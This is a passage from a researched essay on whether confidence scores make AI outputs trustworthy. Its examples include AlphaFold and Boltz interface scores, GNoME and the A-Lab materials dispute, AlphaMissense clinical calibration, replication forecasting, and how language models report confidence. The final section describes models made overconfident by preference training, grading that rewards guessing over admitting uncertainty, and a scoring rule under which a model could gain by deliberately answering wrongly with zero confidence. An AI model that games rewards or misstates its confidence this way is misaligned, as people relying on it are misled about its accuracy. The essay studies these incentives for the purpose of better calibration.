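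Edmunds and colleagues also studied refining predictions by feeding a finished structure back into AlphaFold as a template. This made both scores more variable relative to the true accuracy, especially for complexes. In the group's earlier work, such refinement had raised pLDDT by up to 40 points, which they thought was more than the structures had improved.

Moving from proteins to aptamers, which are short single strands of DNA or RNA that bind to proteins, is an even larger change of target. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* (Zhao, Tram and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with experimental structures for 11 protein–aptamer complexes. Boltz-2, an open-source program modelled on AlphaFold 3, gave nearly all of them an ipTM above 0.8, the usual threshold for a high-quality prediction. Its accuracy where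 the molecules meet was much lower for several, including three that were not in its training data. Because nearly all the scores were high, recalibrating them would do little to separate good predictions from bad ones.

The ipTM scores of AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1, a similar program, followed accuracy more closely, although both programs also got the interface wrong in two of those three complexes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Boltz-2 may be overconfident because its training included simulations of molecules in motion, which could widen the range of shapes it treats as plausible, or because its confidence network differs from AlphaFold 3's. They tested neither explanation, and 11 complexes are too few to establish whether the problem is specific to aptamers.

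Scores can also transfer well to new targets. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested an earlier version, Boltz-1x, on 253 complexes of small molecules with GPCRs, a large class of receptors that many drugs act on. The receptors came from families absent from the training data. Only 37% of the top-ranked predictions placed the small molecule within 2.5 Å of its true position, but more than 75% of predictions with an ipTM above 0.95 did.

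ipTM also helped with a common and serious error, in which Boltz took a molecule that binds elsewhere on the receptor and put it in the main pocket. These predictions consistently had an ipTM below 0.80. pLDDT, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how accurately Boltz had predicted the receptor. Most of the researchers work at Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software they recommend for correcting Boltz's predictions, so the company had no obvious interest in finding that Boltz's own scores work well.

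Even with a cutoff of 0.95, much stricter than the usual 0.8, almost a quarter of the accepted predictions may be wrong. For the new receptors, the ranking of predictions by score was more reliable than the usual interpretation of the scores. Users also can't easily tell in advance when the scores will mislead them. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a prediction's accuracy and how closely the receptor or small molecule resembled the training data.

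### When true positives become rare

Biologists also use ipTM and similar scores to decide whether two proteins interact at all. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of pairs that interact and 1% of pairs that don't, and a researcher applies it to 100,000 candidate pairs.

| Share of candidates that truly interact | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Share of accepted pairs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
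| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

In general, if a fraction *π* of the candidates are true, and the threshold accepts a fraction *t* of the true ones and *f* of the false ones, then

$$\text{share of accepted pairs that are true} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The program, the threshold and the AUROC are the same in every row. The AUROC stays the same because it compares true pairs with false ones regardless of how many there are of each. But if someone tested the threshold on an equal number of true and false pairs and labelled accepted pairs "99% likely", that label would be badly wrong in the last row. It is easy to correct if the new base rate is known. Passing this threshold multiplies the odds that a pair is true by *t*/*f*, or 90, so odds of 1 to 999 become 90 to 999.

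The last row is realistic. *Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold* (Narrowe and Elofsson, 2026) cites estimates that about 0.1% of random pairs of different proteins interact, while 20% to 45% of proteins pair with a second copy of themselves. In the paper's tests, with a threshold that let through 1% of the false pairs of each kind, AlphaFold 2.3 detected 81% of the true pairs of different proteins but only 22% of the proteins that pair with themselves.

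At those rates, if one pair of different proteins in 1,000 interacts, about 7.5% of the accepted pairs are true. If one protein in five pairs with itself, about 85% of the accepted self-pairs are true. AlphaFold's positive results are therefore far more trustworthy for self-pairs, even though it is much worse at detecting them. Narrowe and Elofsson reached a similar conclusion using the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds (higher is better). In a test with two false pairs for every true one, AlphaFold scored 0.93 for different proteins and 0.78 for self-pairs. When they reweighted the results to realistic proportions, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.68.

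Small tests can't show that a threshold is strict enough for such a search. Narrowe and Elofsson used 293 false pairs of different proteins, and none scored above 0.8, but the real false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%. If one pair in 1,000 interacts, the rate must be no higher than about one in 10,000 for 90% of accepted pairs to be true. Confirming that would take roughly 30,000 known false pairs, with none scoring above the threshold.

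The same arithmetic applies to designed binders, new proteins made to attach to a chosen target. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) reports that an ipTM threshold of 0.8 kept 94.1% of the true binders among 200 laboratory-tested pairs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on binders and non-binders, was 80.0%, so it must have let through about 34% of the non-binders. If one design in four binds, about 48% of those that pass would bind. But binders can be much rarer. *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone*, whose method predates filtering by AlphaFold scores, reports fewer than 10 binders from 100,000 designs for some targets. At that rate, the threshold would keep nearly all the binders along with about 34,000 designs that don't bind.

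In *ProtDBench*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested confidence filters on the designs from that earlier work. They ran one set of tests with at most 20,000 non-binders per target and another with the full pool. Success rates were lower on the full pool, which they attribute to its larger number of non-binders. They consider the full pool the more realistic test.

### Choosing designs by their scores

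Protein designers now generate thousands of candidates by computer, predict how well each would fit its target, and test the highest-scoring ones in a laboratory. This selects for good designs, but also for designs that the score overrates. If the designs' true quality and the error in their scores are independent, vary by equal amounts, and both follow a bell curve, then half of a top design's lead over the mean score is error, on average. Generating more candidates raises both the top score and the error in it. A program that alters a design step by step to raise its score may increase the error further, since it can find shapes that the score overrates.

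The purpose of the scores has also shifted. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) traces one set of AlphaFold 2 thresholds to researchers who chose them based on experimental success rates. The developers of Complexa, a later design program, adopted those thresholds as their definition of success in computer tests. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026), which presents Complexa, describes scores of this kind as standard measures of binder quality. Success rates defined this way depend heavily on the threshold. *AlphaDesign*, a paper on a design method built on AlphaFold, reports that 39.1% of its 50-residue binders met the usual computational criteria for success and 6% met stricter ones, but neither figure measures binding.

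Designing with AlphaFold can still work very well in laboratory tests. BindCraft generates binders using AlphaFold 2's trained network, and *one shot design of functional protein binders with bindcraft* (2025) reports experimental success rates of 10% to 100%. Higher ipTM scores can help identify the designs that succeed. *AI-enabled discovery and biochemical optimization of minibinders targeting cancer cell-surface proteins* describes binders designed for three related proteins and rescored with two newer programs. Higher ipTM scores were associated with experimental success, although the success rate varied widely among the three targets.

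*Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, a 2025 analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designs for 15 targets, examined more than 200 structural, energy and confidence measures for each design. The best single predictors of success were measures of the interface, above all a newer score called ipSAE. ipTM averages over every residue in the partner chain, including any loose tail that plays no part in binding. In the earlier example of two 200-residue chains, if half of the partner chain is 2 Å off and the other half is a floppy tail 20 Å off, the ipTM is about 0.52 even though the interface is good. ipSAE counts only pairs of residues across the interface and adjusts for the interface's size, so the tail doesn't lower the score.

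The analysis compared scores by average precision. For each true binder in a score's ranking, precision is the share of binders among the designs from the top of the ranking down to that one. Average precision is the mean of those shares. ipSAE's average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE, a score many designers had been using, which averages the predicted aligned error across the interface.

ipSAE is still no universal cure. For proteins that pair with themselves, Narrowe and Elofsson found it no better than ipTM. The false positives there tended to have structural relatives that do form such pairs, and the choice of formula does nothing about that. The best cutoff for ipSAE also varies. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* gives median fitted cutoffs from 0.301 to 0.504, and its authors chose to report the score itself because the best cutoff depends on the data used to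 fit it.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a test of designs chosen mainly by ipSAE. Two of Anthropic's AI models generated the designs, ranked them with three structure-prediction programs, and delivered 30 per target in each run. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 designs for 15 targets, and 354 bound (27%). In the three largest sets of runs, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs.

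Scores were still informative after this selection, with an average precision within targets of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for a random order. When Shanehsazzadeh rescored the same designs with seven programs not used in the ranking, average precision rose to 0.57. This is consistent with selection making the original scores less informative, although a combination of seven programs might beat a combination of three anyway. Liu and colleagues also found that different programs, given the same filtering rule, identified largely different sets of true binders, so requiring several programs to agree discards most of the binders.

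The scores were much less useful for predicting which targets would have few or no successful designs. None of 90 designs bound to a bacterial protein called MBP, 3 of 90 bound to an artificial protein called BBF-14, and 1 of 30 bound to an enzyme called 15-PGDH. The median scores for these three targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, slightly below the median of 0.72 for VEGF-A, a human growth factor to which 54 of 90 designs bound. Among the designs that did bind, a higher score was only weakly related to tighter binding. *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, a 2026 reanalysis of two public collections of designs, found that features of a design's sequence, derived from models of natural proteins, provide information about success that structural scores do not.

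### Conditions under which the scores work

Structure-prediction scores are most dependable under five conditions.

1. There is plentiful, independent ground truth. Cazals and Sarti (2026), in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, put the PDB at about 230,000 experimental structures, against roughly 200 million known protein sequences. That is about one structure for every 870 sequences, but it was enough to train the scores and test them. For aptamers, Zhao and colleagues could find only 11 suitable complexes released after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. Independence may also weaken as more crystallographers start from AlphaFold's predictions, particularly where their own data are too blurry to correct a mistake.

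2. There is an exact measure of error. Anyone with a predicted structure and an experimental one can calculate lDDT and get the same answer. Binding is harder to judge. The two laboratories in Shanehsazzadeh's study initially agreed on 89% of the designs that both had measured. Narrowe and Elofsson had a worse problem, since it is difficult to establish that a protein never pairs with itself under any conditions.

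3. New items resemble the old ones, and true positives are about as common among them. Sequence similarity alone isn't a sufficient test of resemblance, as the GPCR results show. The safest course is to check a sample of the new kind of target against experiment before relying on a threshold from elsewhere.

4. The score is not itself the target of optimisation. Where designers do have to select by a score, they can keep another program out of the selection and use it as a partial check. It may share the first program's blind spots, because most of these programs learned from the same PDB structures, so laboratory tests remain necessary.

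5. Fresh outcomes keep arriving. Test sets wear out as developers add them to training data. Six of the 11 aptamer complexes were already in Boltz-2's training set, as were 73 of the 253 GPCR complexes. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with Boltz-2, most of the improvement over Boltz-1x came from structures that Boltz-2 had trained on, and there was no significant difference on the rest. The PDB continues to release new structures, so researchers can replace the tests that training has used up.

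## Is a score on every output necessary for trust?

Trusting an output means acting on it without checking it. The argument that trust requires a score on each output has four premises:

1. There are more outputs than people can check.
2. Some outputs are wrong.
3. Acting on a wrong output is costly.
4. Users can't tell by looking which outputs are wrong.

If all four are true, the argument goes, users can trust an output only if it carries a score that someone has tested against ground truth. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that studies the reliability of research, makes a similar argument about the scientific literature. By its figures, annual output rose from just under 4 million publications in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024. It warns that AI-generated research could make evaluation, rather than production, the limit on the growth of knowledge.

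The premises don't quite establish that trust requires a score on every output. People take aspirin without a score for each tablet because the factory rarely makes a bad one. Very high accuracy can leave too few errors to matter, and an easy check makes a large number of outputs manageable. If somebody will test every output before using it, a wrong one only wastes a test. A producer's track record may also justify relying on its outputs as a group, even if nobody knows which ones are wrong.

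### Predictions that someone will test anyway

GNoME, Google DeepMind's system for finding new inorganic crystals, predicted 2.2 million of them. About 380,000 are theoretically stable, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, meaning that no combination of other substances with the same overall proportions of elements has a lower energy. The lowest energies available at each composition form a boundary called the convex hull, and *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* explains that GNoME's developers judged candidates by their energy relative to it. The number attached to each crystal was therefore an estimated energy, not the probability that a chemist could make it.

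A predicted crystal has to be made before anyone can build a battery from it, so a false prediction does little harm beyond a failed synthesis. But a synthesis can take months, and even at one month each, making all 380,000 predicted crystals would take about 32,000 years of laboratory work. Chemists have to choose which ones to attempt, and for that they need a score with good discrimination. Calibration matters less here, although it would help them plan how many attempts to pay for.

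Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases of calculated structures list as stable or nearly so. Eight formed as ordered crystals, though two of these had a different arrangement from the one predicted to be most stable. Other chemists had already reported three of the eight. Among the failures, 11 samples separated into several other substances and 10 were disordered versions of the predicted crystal. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same positions at random, whereas the calculations assign each position to a single element.

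Three easily computed criteria would have avoided most of the failures. A compound passes if its energy is below the hull in one of the databases, if a simulation of its vibrations finds it stable, and if a separate model gives it less than a 20% probability of disorder. Eleven compounds passed, and eight of those formed. None of the other 23 did. Used as a pass-or-fail score, the criteria have an AUROC of 0.94 and would have cut the attempts per success from 4.3 to 1.4. However, the researchers identified the criteria after seeing the results, and with so few compounds, the true success rate among those that pass could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%.

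The energies are less certain than they appear when reported as single figures. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. Publishing that disagreement alongside each compound would give users a crude estimate of uncertainty with almost no extra work.

GNoME's own crystals have drawn similar criticism. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rearranged the elements among the positions in 23 GNoME crystals. In 18, the energy changed so little that the elements should mix at room temperature. None of the 10 experimentally known crystals in the same test behaved this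 way. The 23 had already failed a plausibility rule, so the result isn't a failure rate for GNoME as a whole.

Applying the full set of plausibility rules to one crystal takes less than a millionth of the processor time of a standard energy calculation, which is about 100 processor-hours. Applying it to all 380,000 crystals would take less than 38 processor-hours. Even a rough score for disorder would have made the list more useful, although people could benefit from the list without trusting it.

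### A cheap check that needed checking

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, to make predicted compounds and identify the products without human help. In 2023 they reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. If such a laboratory could test every prediction, scores on the predictions would matter much less.

Other chemists soon disputed the identifications. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the results and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials (Chemistry World, 2024). They found that two-thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of compounds already known to be disordered. Palgrave also likened the software's fitting of the X-ray diffraction patterns to the work of a complete novice. In reply to Palgrave's early criticism, Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders,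 had already said that a human could do a better fit, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later re-examined the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They said they had meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 compounds from 57 targets. This count includes compounds that may not be new to science and, as Di Gianluca and colleagues point out, partly disordered versions of the targets, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the critics' count of zero.

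The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between computing a candidate, carrying out a synthesis and confirming what the synthesis produced. The dispute cast little doubt on the A-Lab's ability to carry out syntheses. The weak point was confirmation. The headline result was a count of successes, with no probability for each one. Calibrated probabilities might have flagged the four inconclusive cases before publication.

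A disorder score on each target could have flagged many more problems. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that 22 of 35 A-Lab successes correspond to disordered compounds already known from experiments. In the test by Di Gianluca and colleagues, none of the 14 compounds with a disorder probability above 50% formed as predicted. But a better score for disorder or identification would not have settled what "new" meant, or replaced a literature search. Di Gianluca and colleagues also had trouble with this when one database labelled a compound of yttrium, tin and copper "theoretical", although another listed it as known.

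A check that takes little effort to run can replace scores if it covers everything the user cares about and rarely makes errors. A program that checks every step of a formal proof comes close to meeting both conditions when the user cares only about whether the proof is valid. A check that is often wrong is effectively another score, and someone has to measure its error rate.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* ranks kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate them. The easiest is work whose only aim is to improve a number. Experiments and mathematics are harder, though people have strong methods for judging them. Conceptual research is hardest, because people have to judge it mainly by thinking about it. What a diffraction pattern shows is a question of the middle kind, but the A-Lab's software reduced it to a count of successes.

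### How accurate is accurate enough?

A missense variant is a one-letter change in DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Some cause disease, but most are harmless. Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023) introduced AlphaMissense, which gives each of the 71 million possible human missense variants a score from 0 to 1. It labels 57% of them "likely benign" and 32% "likely pathogenic" (likely to cause disease). Experts had classified about 0.1% of the 71 million. DeepMind chose a threshold at which 90% of the labels were correct on a database of known variants.

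Whether 90% is enough depends on the consequences of acting on a label. Suppose acting on a correct output brings a benefit *b* and acting on a wrong one does harm *h*. Acting on an output with a probability *p* of being right is worthwhile if

$$p > r, \qquad r = \frac{h}{b+h}$$

where *r* is the required accuracy. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the required accuracy is 90%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, it is 99%. The calculation assumes that harms simply add up, which would be too optimistic if many errors had the same cause or if a single error could ruin a whole project.

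Even a highly accurate classifier can make too many errors when each user receives many outputs. The average person carries more than 9,000 missense variants, so a classifier that mislabelled only 1% of harmless variants would produce about 90 false alarms per patient. The share of "pathogenic" labels that are correct also depends on how common pathogenic variants are. If a threshold made 90% of these labels correct in a database of known variants with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, only 29% would be correct at the same threshold in a population where 4.4% of variants were pathogenic.

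Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) used that 4.4% estimate in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, working with ClinGen, a consortium that sets standards for interpreting genetic variants. Their method came from *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022). It uses known variants to estimate the probability that a variant with a particular score causes disease, after adjusting for how common harmful variants are. This differs from the average accuracy of everything above a threshold, because variants just above the threshold are usually less certain than the average.

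The clinical guidelines combine several kinds of evidence, and a proposed point system gives stronger evidence more points. AlphaMissense's scores convert as follows.

| AlphaMissense score | Evidence that the variant is pathogenic | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.564–0.791 | None | 0 |
| 0.792–0.905 | Supporting | 1 |
| 0.906–0.971 | Moderate | 2 |
| 0.972–0.989 | Between moderate and strong | 3 |
| 0.990 or more | Strong | 4 |

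The developers' threshold for "likely pathogenic" was 0.564, so variants in the top row get that label even though their scores provide no clinical evidence of disease. Google DeepMind had said the predictions were not designed for direct clinical use. Bergquist and colleagues found that the thresholds recommended by the developers of another predictor, ESM1b, also did not reach the weakest level of evidence. They argue for independent calibration partly because developers' close knowledge of their methods and data can influence their assessments.

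Even the recalibrated scores can't establish a diagnosis alone. About 12.5% of variants in a large population database score high enough on AlphaMissense to count as at least supporting evidence. If only 4.4% of variants are pathogenic, at least 65% of those high-scoring variants are harmless. That error rate would be unacceptable for a diagnosis, but the guidelines require other evidence, such as laboratory results or data from affected families.

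The right conversion can also vary by gene. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* finds that AlphaMissense works well for BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, when scores of 0.65 or less count as evidence that a variant is harmless and scores of 0.75 or more count as evidence that it causes disease. A BRCA1 variant scoring 0.60 is "likely pathogenic" by the developers' threshold and uninformative by the genome-wide one, but by the BRCA1 thresholds it belongs to a group whose scores reduce the odds of disease by a factor of about 7.5.

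Calibrated scores have helped clinicians, but modestly. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* covers 300 people with rare diseases and over 3,400 disease-associated genes. With earlier predictors recalibrated, the median person had one rare variant with strong computational evidence of disease, few enough for a specialist to investigate. Dubé, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations*, applied recalibrated thresholds for eight predictors to variants from clinical tests. A median of 5% of the variants of uncertain significance moved to another category, and none moved to "pathogenic".

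### Track records and published research

A track record is evidence about the process that produces the outputs. It can justify trust if someone has measured the producer's accuracy on similar work, that accuracy is higher than the user requires, and the producer hasn't changed much since. The aspirin factory meets these conditions, but researchers working on unfamiliar problems often don't.

In materials science, apparently similar methods have had very different success rates. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family. Another group took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides, and none of its 15 candidates formed. Either group's success rate would have poorly predicted the other's.

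Published social science has a large enough record to measure. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme called SCORE to test whether people or machines could assign confidence scores to published claims. Adam Russell, the programme manager who proposed it, envisioned a kind of credit score for science (Zimmer, New York Times, 2026). According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018.

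SCORE's researchers tried to replicate claims from 164 of the papers with new data, and counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49% of the papers replicated by that standard, as did 151 of the 274 individual claims (55%). A failed replication doesn't prove a claim false, since the new study could be wrong or the circumstances could differ. But if a randomly chosen claim has a 55% chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong claim is no more than about 1.2 times the benefit from a right one. Choosing a claim by its field would not help much, because no field was consistently more repeatable than the others.

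The human forecasts were informative. One SCORE team ran prediction markets, in which participants traded assets whose value depended on the outcomes of replications. Another had groups discuss each claim, then combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports an AUROC of 0.76 for both methods. The markets classified 73% of claims correctly and the discussion groups 68%, but the test included only 37 replications. Three machine systems did much worse. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* reports that their scores somewhat resembled human judgements but did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

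The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition for automated forecasts. A forecast of 50% for every claim would get a Brier score of 0.25 without using any information about the claims. The table uses each team's best model in each round.

| Round | Claims tested | Share that replicated | Teams better than 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between top-scored and bottom-scored fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
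| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median AUROC rose from 0.53 in round 1 to 0.66 in round 2. In round 2, 78% of the top-scored fifth of claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom fifth. Acting on all the claims in that top fifth would do more good than harm even if a wrong claim did 3.5 times as much harm as a right one did good. In round 3, only 61% of the top fifth replicated, so the ratio of harm to benefit could be no higher than about 1.6.

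Round 3 used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The models still distinguished fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that did not, but their highest scores were too high. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams may have expected the replication rate of earlier rounds to continue. It also cautions that 41 claims are too few for strong conclusions about calibration.

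The Center for Open Science wants models to achieve Brier scores consistently below 0.20 for automated forecasts to be a viable way of evaluating research. A calibrated model could reach 0.20 by dividing claims into two equal groups, with replication rates of about 72% and 28%. Such a model would be very useful for deciding which studies to repeat, but more than a quarter of the claims in the better group would still fail to replicate. The shortage of ground truth probably makes progress harder. Experts had classified about 80,000 missense variants when AlphaMissense appeared, whereas SCORE attempted to replicate only 274 claims.

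### When a score is a precondition

Scores on individual outputs are a precondition for trust when users have to act on outputs without checking them, the average accuracy is below the required accuracy *r*, and some of the outputs are reliable enough to use. If the required accuracy is 95%, users of system A, which scores every output 0.80, can't safely act on any of them unchecked. Users of system B can act on the 60,000 outputs scored 0.98, which they couldn't pick out without the scores.

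If average accuracy is already above *r*, scores are optional. They can still improve results by showing which outputs to leave out, but that benefit has to justify the resources needed to produce and test them. If no group of outputs reaches *r*, even perfectly calibrated scores can't justify acting on any of them, though they can help decide what to check next.

The information can come from outside the system that produced the output, and one estimate can cover many outputs. If a producer's record shows that its short programs are right more often than its long ones, anyone who knows a new program's length can give it one of two scores. A sufficiently detailed track record therefore works as a scoring system, and so does a fallible check with known error rates. Under these conditions, users still need some tested way to separate the outputs that meet their required accuracy from those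 that don't.

AlphaFold's database meets the conditions for many uses, because poorly predicted regions are common and experimenters can't check 200 million structures. A chemist choosing crystals to synthesise has less need of a score, because the synthesis is itself a check and the score only affects how many attempts it takes. Someone basing a policy on a single published claim might require 90% accuracy, and even the top-scored fifth of claims in the replication competition would not be reliable enough for that, so they would need further evidence, such as a replication.

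## Can language models tell which of their answers are right?

AlphaFold's confidence scores come from a small network that its developers trained to predict one precisely defined kind of error. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude usually have no such network. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a finished proof or literature review doesn't come with a confidence score. Researchers have found several ways to get one.

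### Ways to get a score

The most direct method uses the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running it picks a token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. Longer answers are harder to score because each probability applies to one wording, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It is Paris" and 0.1 to "The capital is Paris", its confidence in Paris is 0.9, but no single wording has more than 0.5. Another problem is that when a model reasons at length before answering, the tokens that repeat its conclusion as the final answer tend to have a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was wrong.

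Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem by showing a model its own answer and asking whether it was true or false. They used the probability of the token "True" as the score. The score was more accurate when they first showed the model several other answers it had produced to the same question.

A simpler method is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model, including those whose developers don't publish token probabilities, so many public tests use it. But the model generates the percentage as text, and ordinary text prediction doesn't guarantee that a model that writes "90%" is right 90% of the time. The timing of the request can also matter. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which many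 models were more overconfident after answering than before.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Suppose a model gives the year of an event as 1912 in seven of ten attempts, 1913 in two and 1921 in one. The share of the largest group, 0.7, can serve as a confidence score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use all the groups. A second model sorts the answers by meaning, so that differently worded versions of one claim count together, and the score is

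$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

where *P*(*c*) is the share of the answers in group *c*. It is 0.80 in this example and would be zero if all ten attempts agreed. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, this score had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.70 for the true-or-false question. But it can't detect an error that the model makes every time. It also multiplies the cost, and it is hard to apply to long outputs, since two research reports can agree on one claim and disagree on the next.

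The method most similar to pLDDT is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. Researchers run the model on thousands of questions with known answers, save the activations, label each answer right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reported that probes classified statements as true or false with 71% to 83% accuracy. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on one kind of task often failed on another. It also found cases where the activations indicated the right answer while the model kept writing a wrong one. Probes can therefore recover information that the text leaves out, but they need training examples with known answers from the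 same kind of work they will be used on.

The remaining approach is to train the model itself to state good probabilities, and it depends on what the training rewards.

### What the reward pays for

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using the same kind of logarithmic penalty as for AlphaFold's confidence network. This penalty pushes the model's probabilities towards the true frequencies. As this would suggest, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

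The next stage of training often made calibration worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns their preferences, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice questions before this stage and 0.074 after it. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect, which temperature scaling largely corrected, so the training had mostly distorted the scores' values rather than their order.

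*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that when models trained on human feedback stated their confidence as a percentage, those percentages were often better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Other researchers traced the models' overconfidence to the human preferences used in training. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the people who compared answers were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models, which score answers in place of those people, gave higher marks to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality.

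Grading against known answers removes that bias but can create another. Suppose the best answer a model can find has a 30% chance of being right. If right answers earn one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect its score, so it averages the same 0.3 points whether it writes "30% sure" or "certain".

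Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that nearly all of the popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI, where several of them worked, published an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

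Some errors would remain even with better grading. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model trained only on text must make mistakes about arbitrary facts that the text rarely mentions. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect such a model to be wrong about at least a fifth of birthdays. The model could still decline to answer, so they propose making it worthwhile to decline. The instructions would state a threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, declining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance earns −0.2, so the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

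Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the answer and reward the score instead. The model states an answer and a confidence *q*, and it earns

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

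This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the best report is the true probability. The table shows the average reward for the answer with a 30% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | One point if right | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.27 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −0.40 |

An honest report scores *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also cannot gain by giving a worse answer. Some penalties that favour honest probabilities lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.31 points on average by reporting that chance honestly. It could avoid the loss by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. This scores better on average whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

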